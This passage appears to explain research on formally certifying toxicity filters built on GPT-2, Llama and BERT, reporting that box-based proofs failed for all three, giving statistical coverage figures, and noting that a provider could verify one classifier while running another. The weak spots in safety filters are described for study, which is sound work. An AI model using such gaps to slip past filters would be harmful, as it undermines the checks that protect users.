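The final step converts this total into a score between 0 and 1, and a higher total always gives a higher score. If the lowest total in the box gives a score above the threshold, the filter denies everything in the box. For example, if there are two numbers, both between 1 and 3, with weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. This converts to a score of 0.27, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would allow some points in the box.

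All three filters failed, because every box that Kezins and colleagues drew, including smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts, contained points that the filter would allow. This is less serious than it sounds, because a box with thousands of dimensions is mostly empty space, and the failing points may not correspond to any text that a person could write. The method can't turn a point back into a prompt, so nobody can check. For Llama, a single box also caught only 23% of new toxic texts, so even a successful proof would not have covered most of them.

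A softer version models the toxic texts as overlapping bell-shaped distributions and calculates how much of each lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the certified coverage was 90% for the GPT-2 filter, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures depend on how well the distributions represent toxic text in general, so they are closer to statistical estimates than to guarantees.

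The calculation covers only the last layer and doesn't show which classifier the provider runs. A provider could submit an excellent classifier for verification and use a useless one for its customers. Attestation could rule out this substitution if the protected program contained the verified classifier, instead of calling one through an outside service as Jin and colleagues did.
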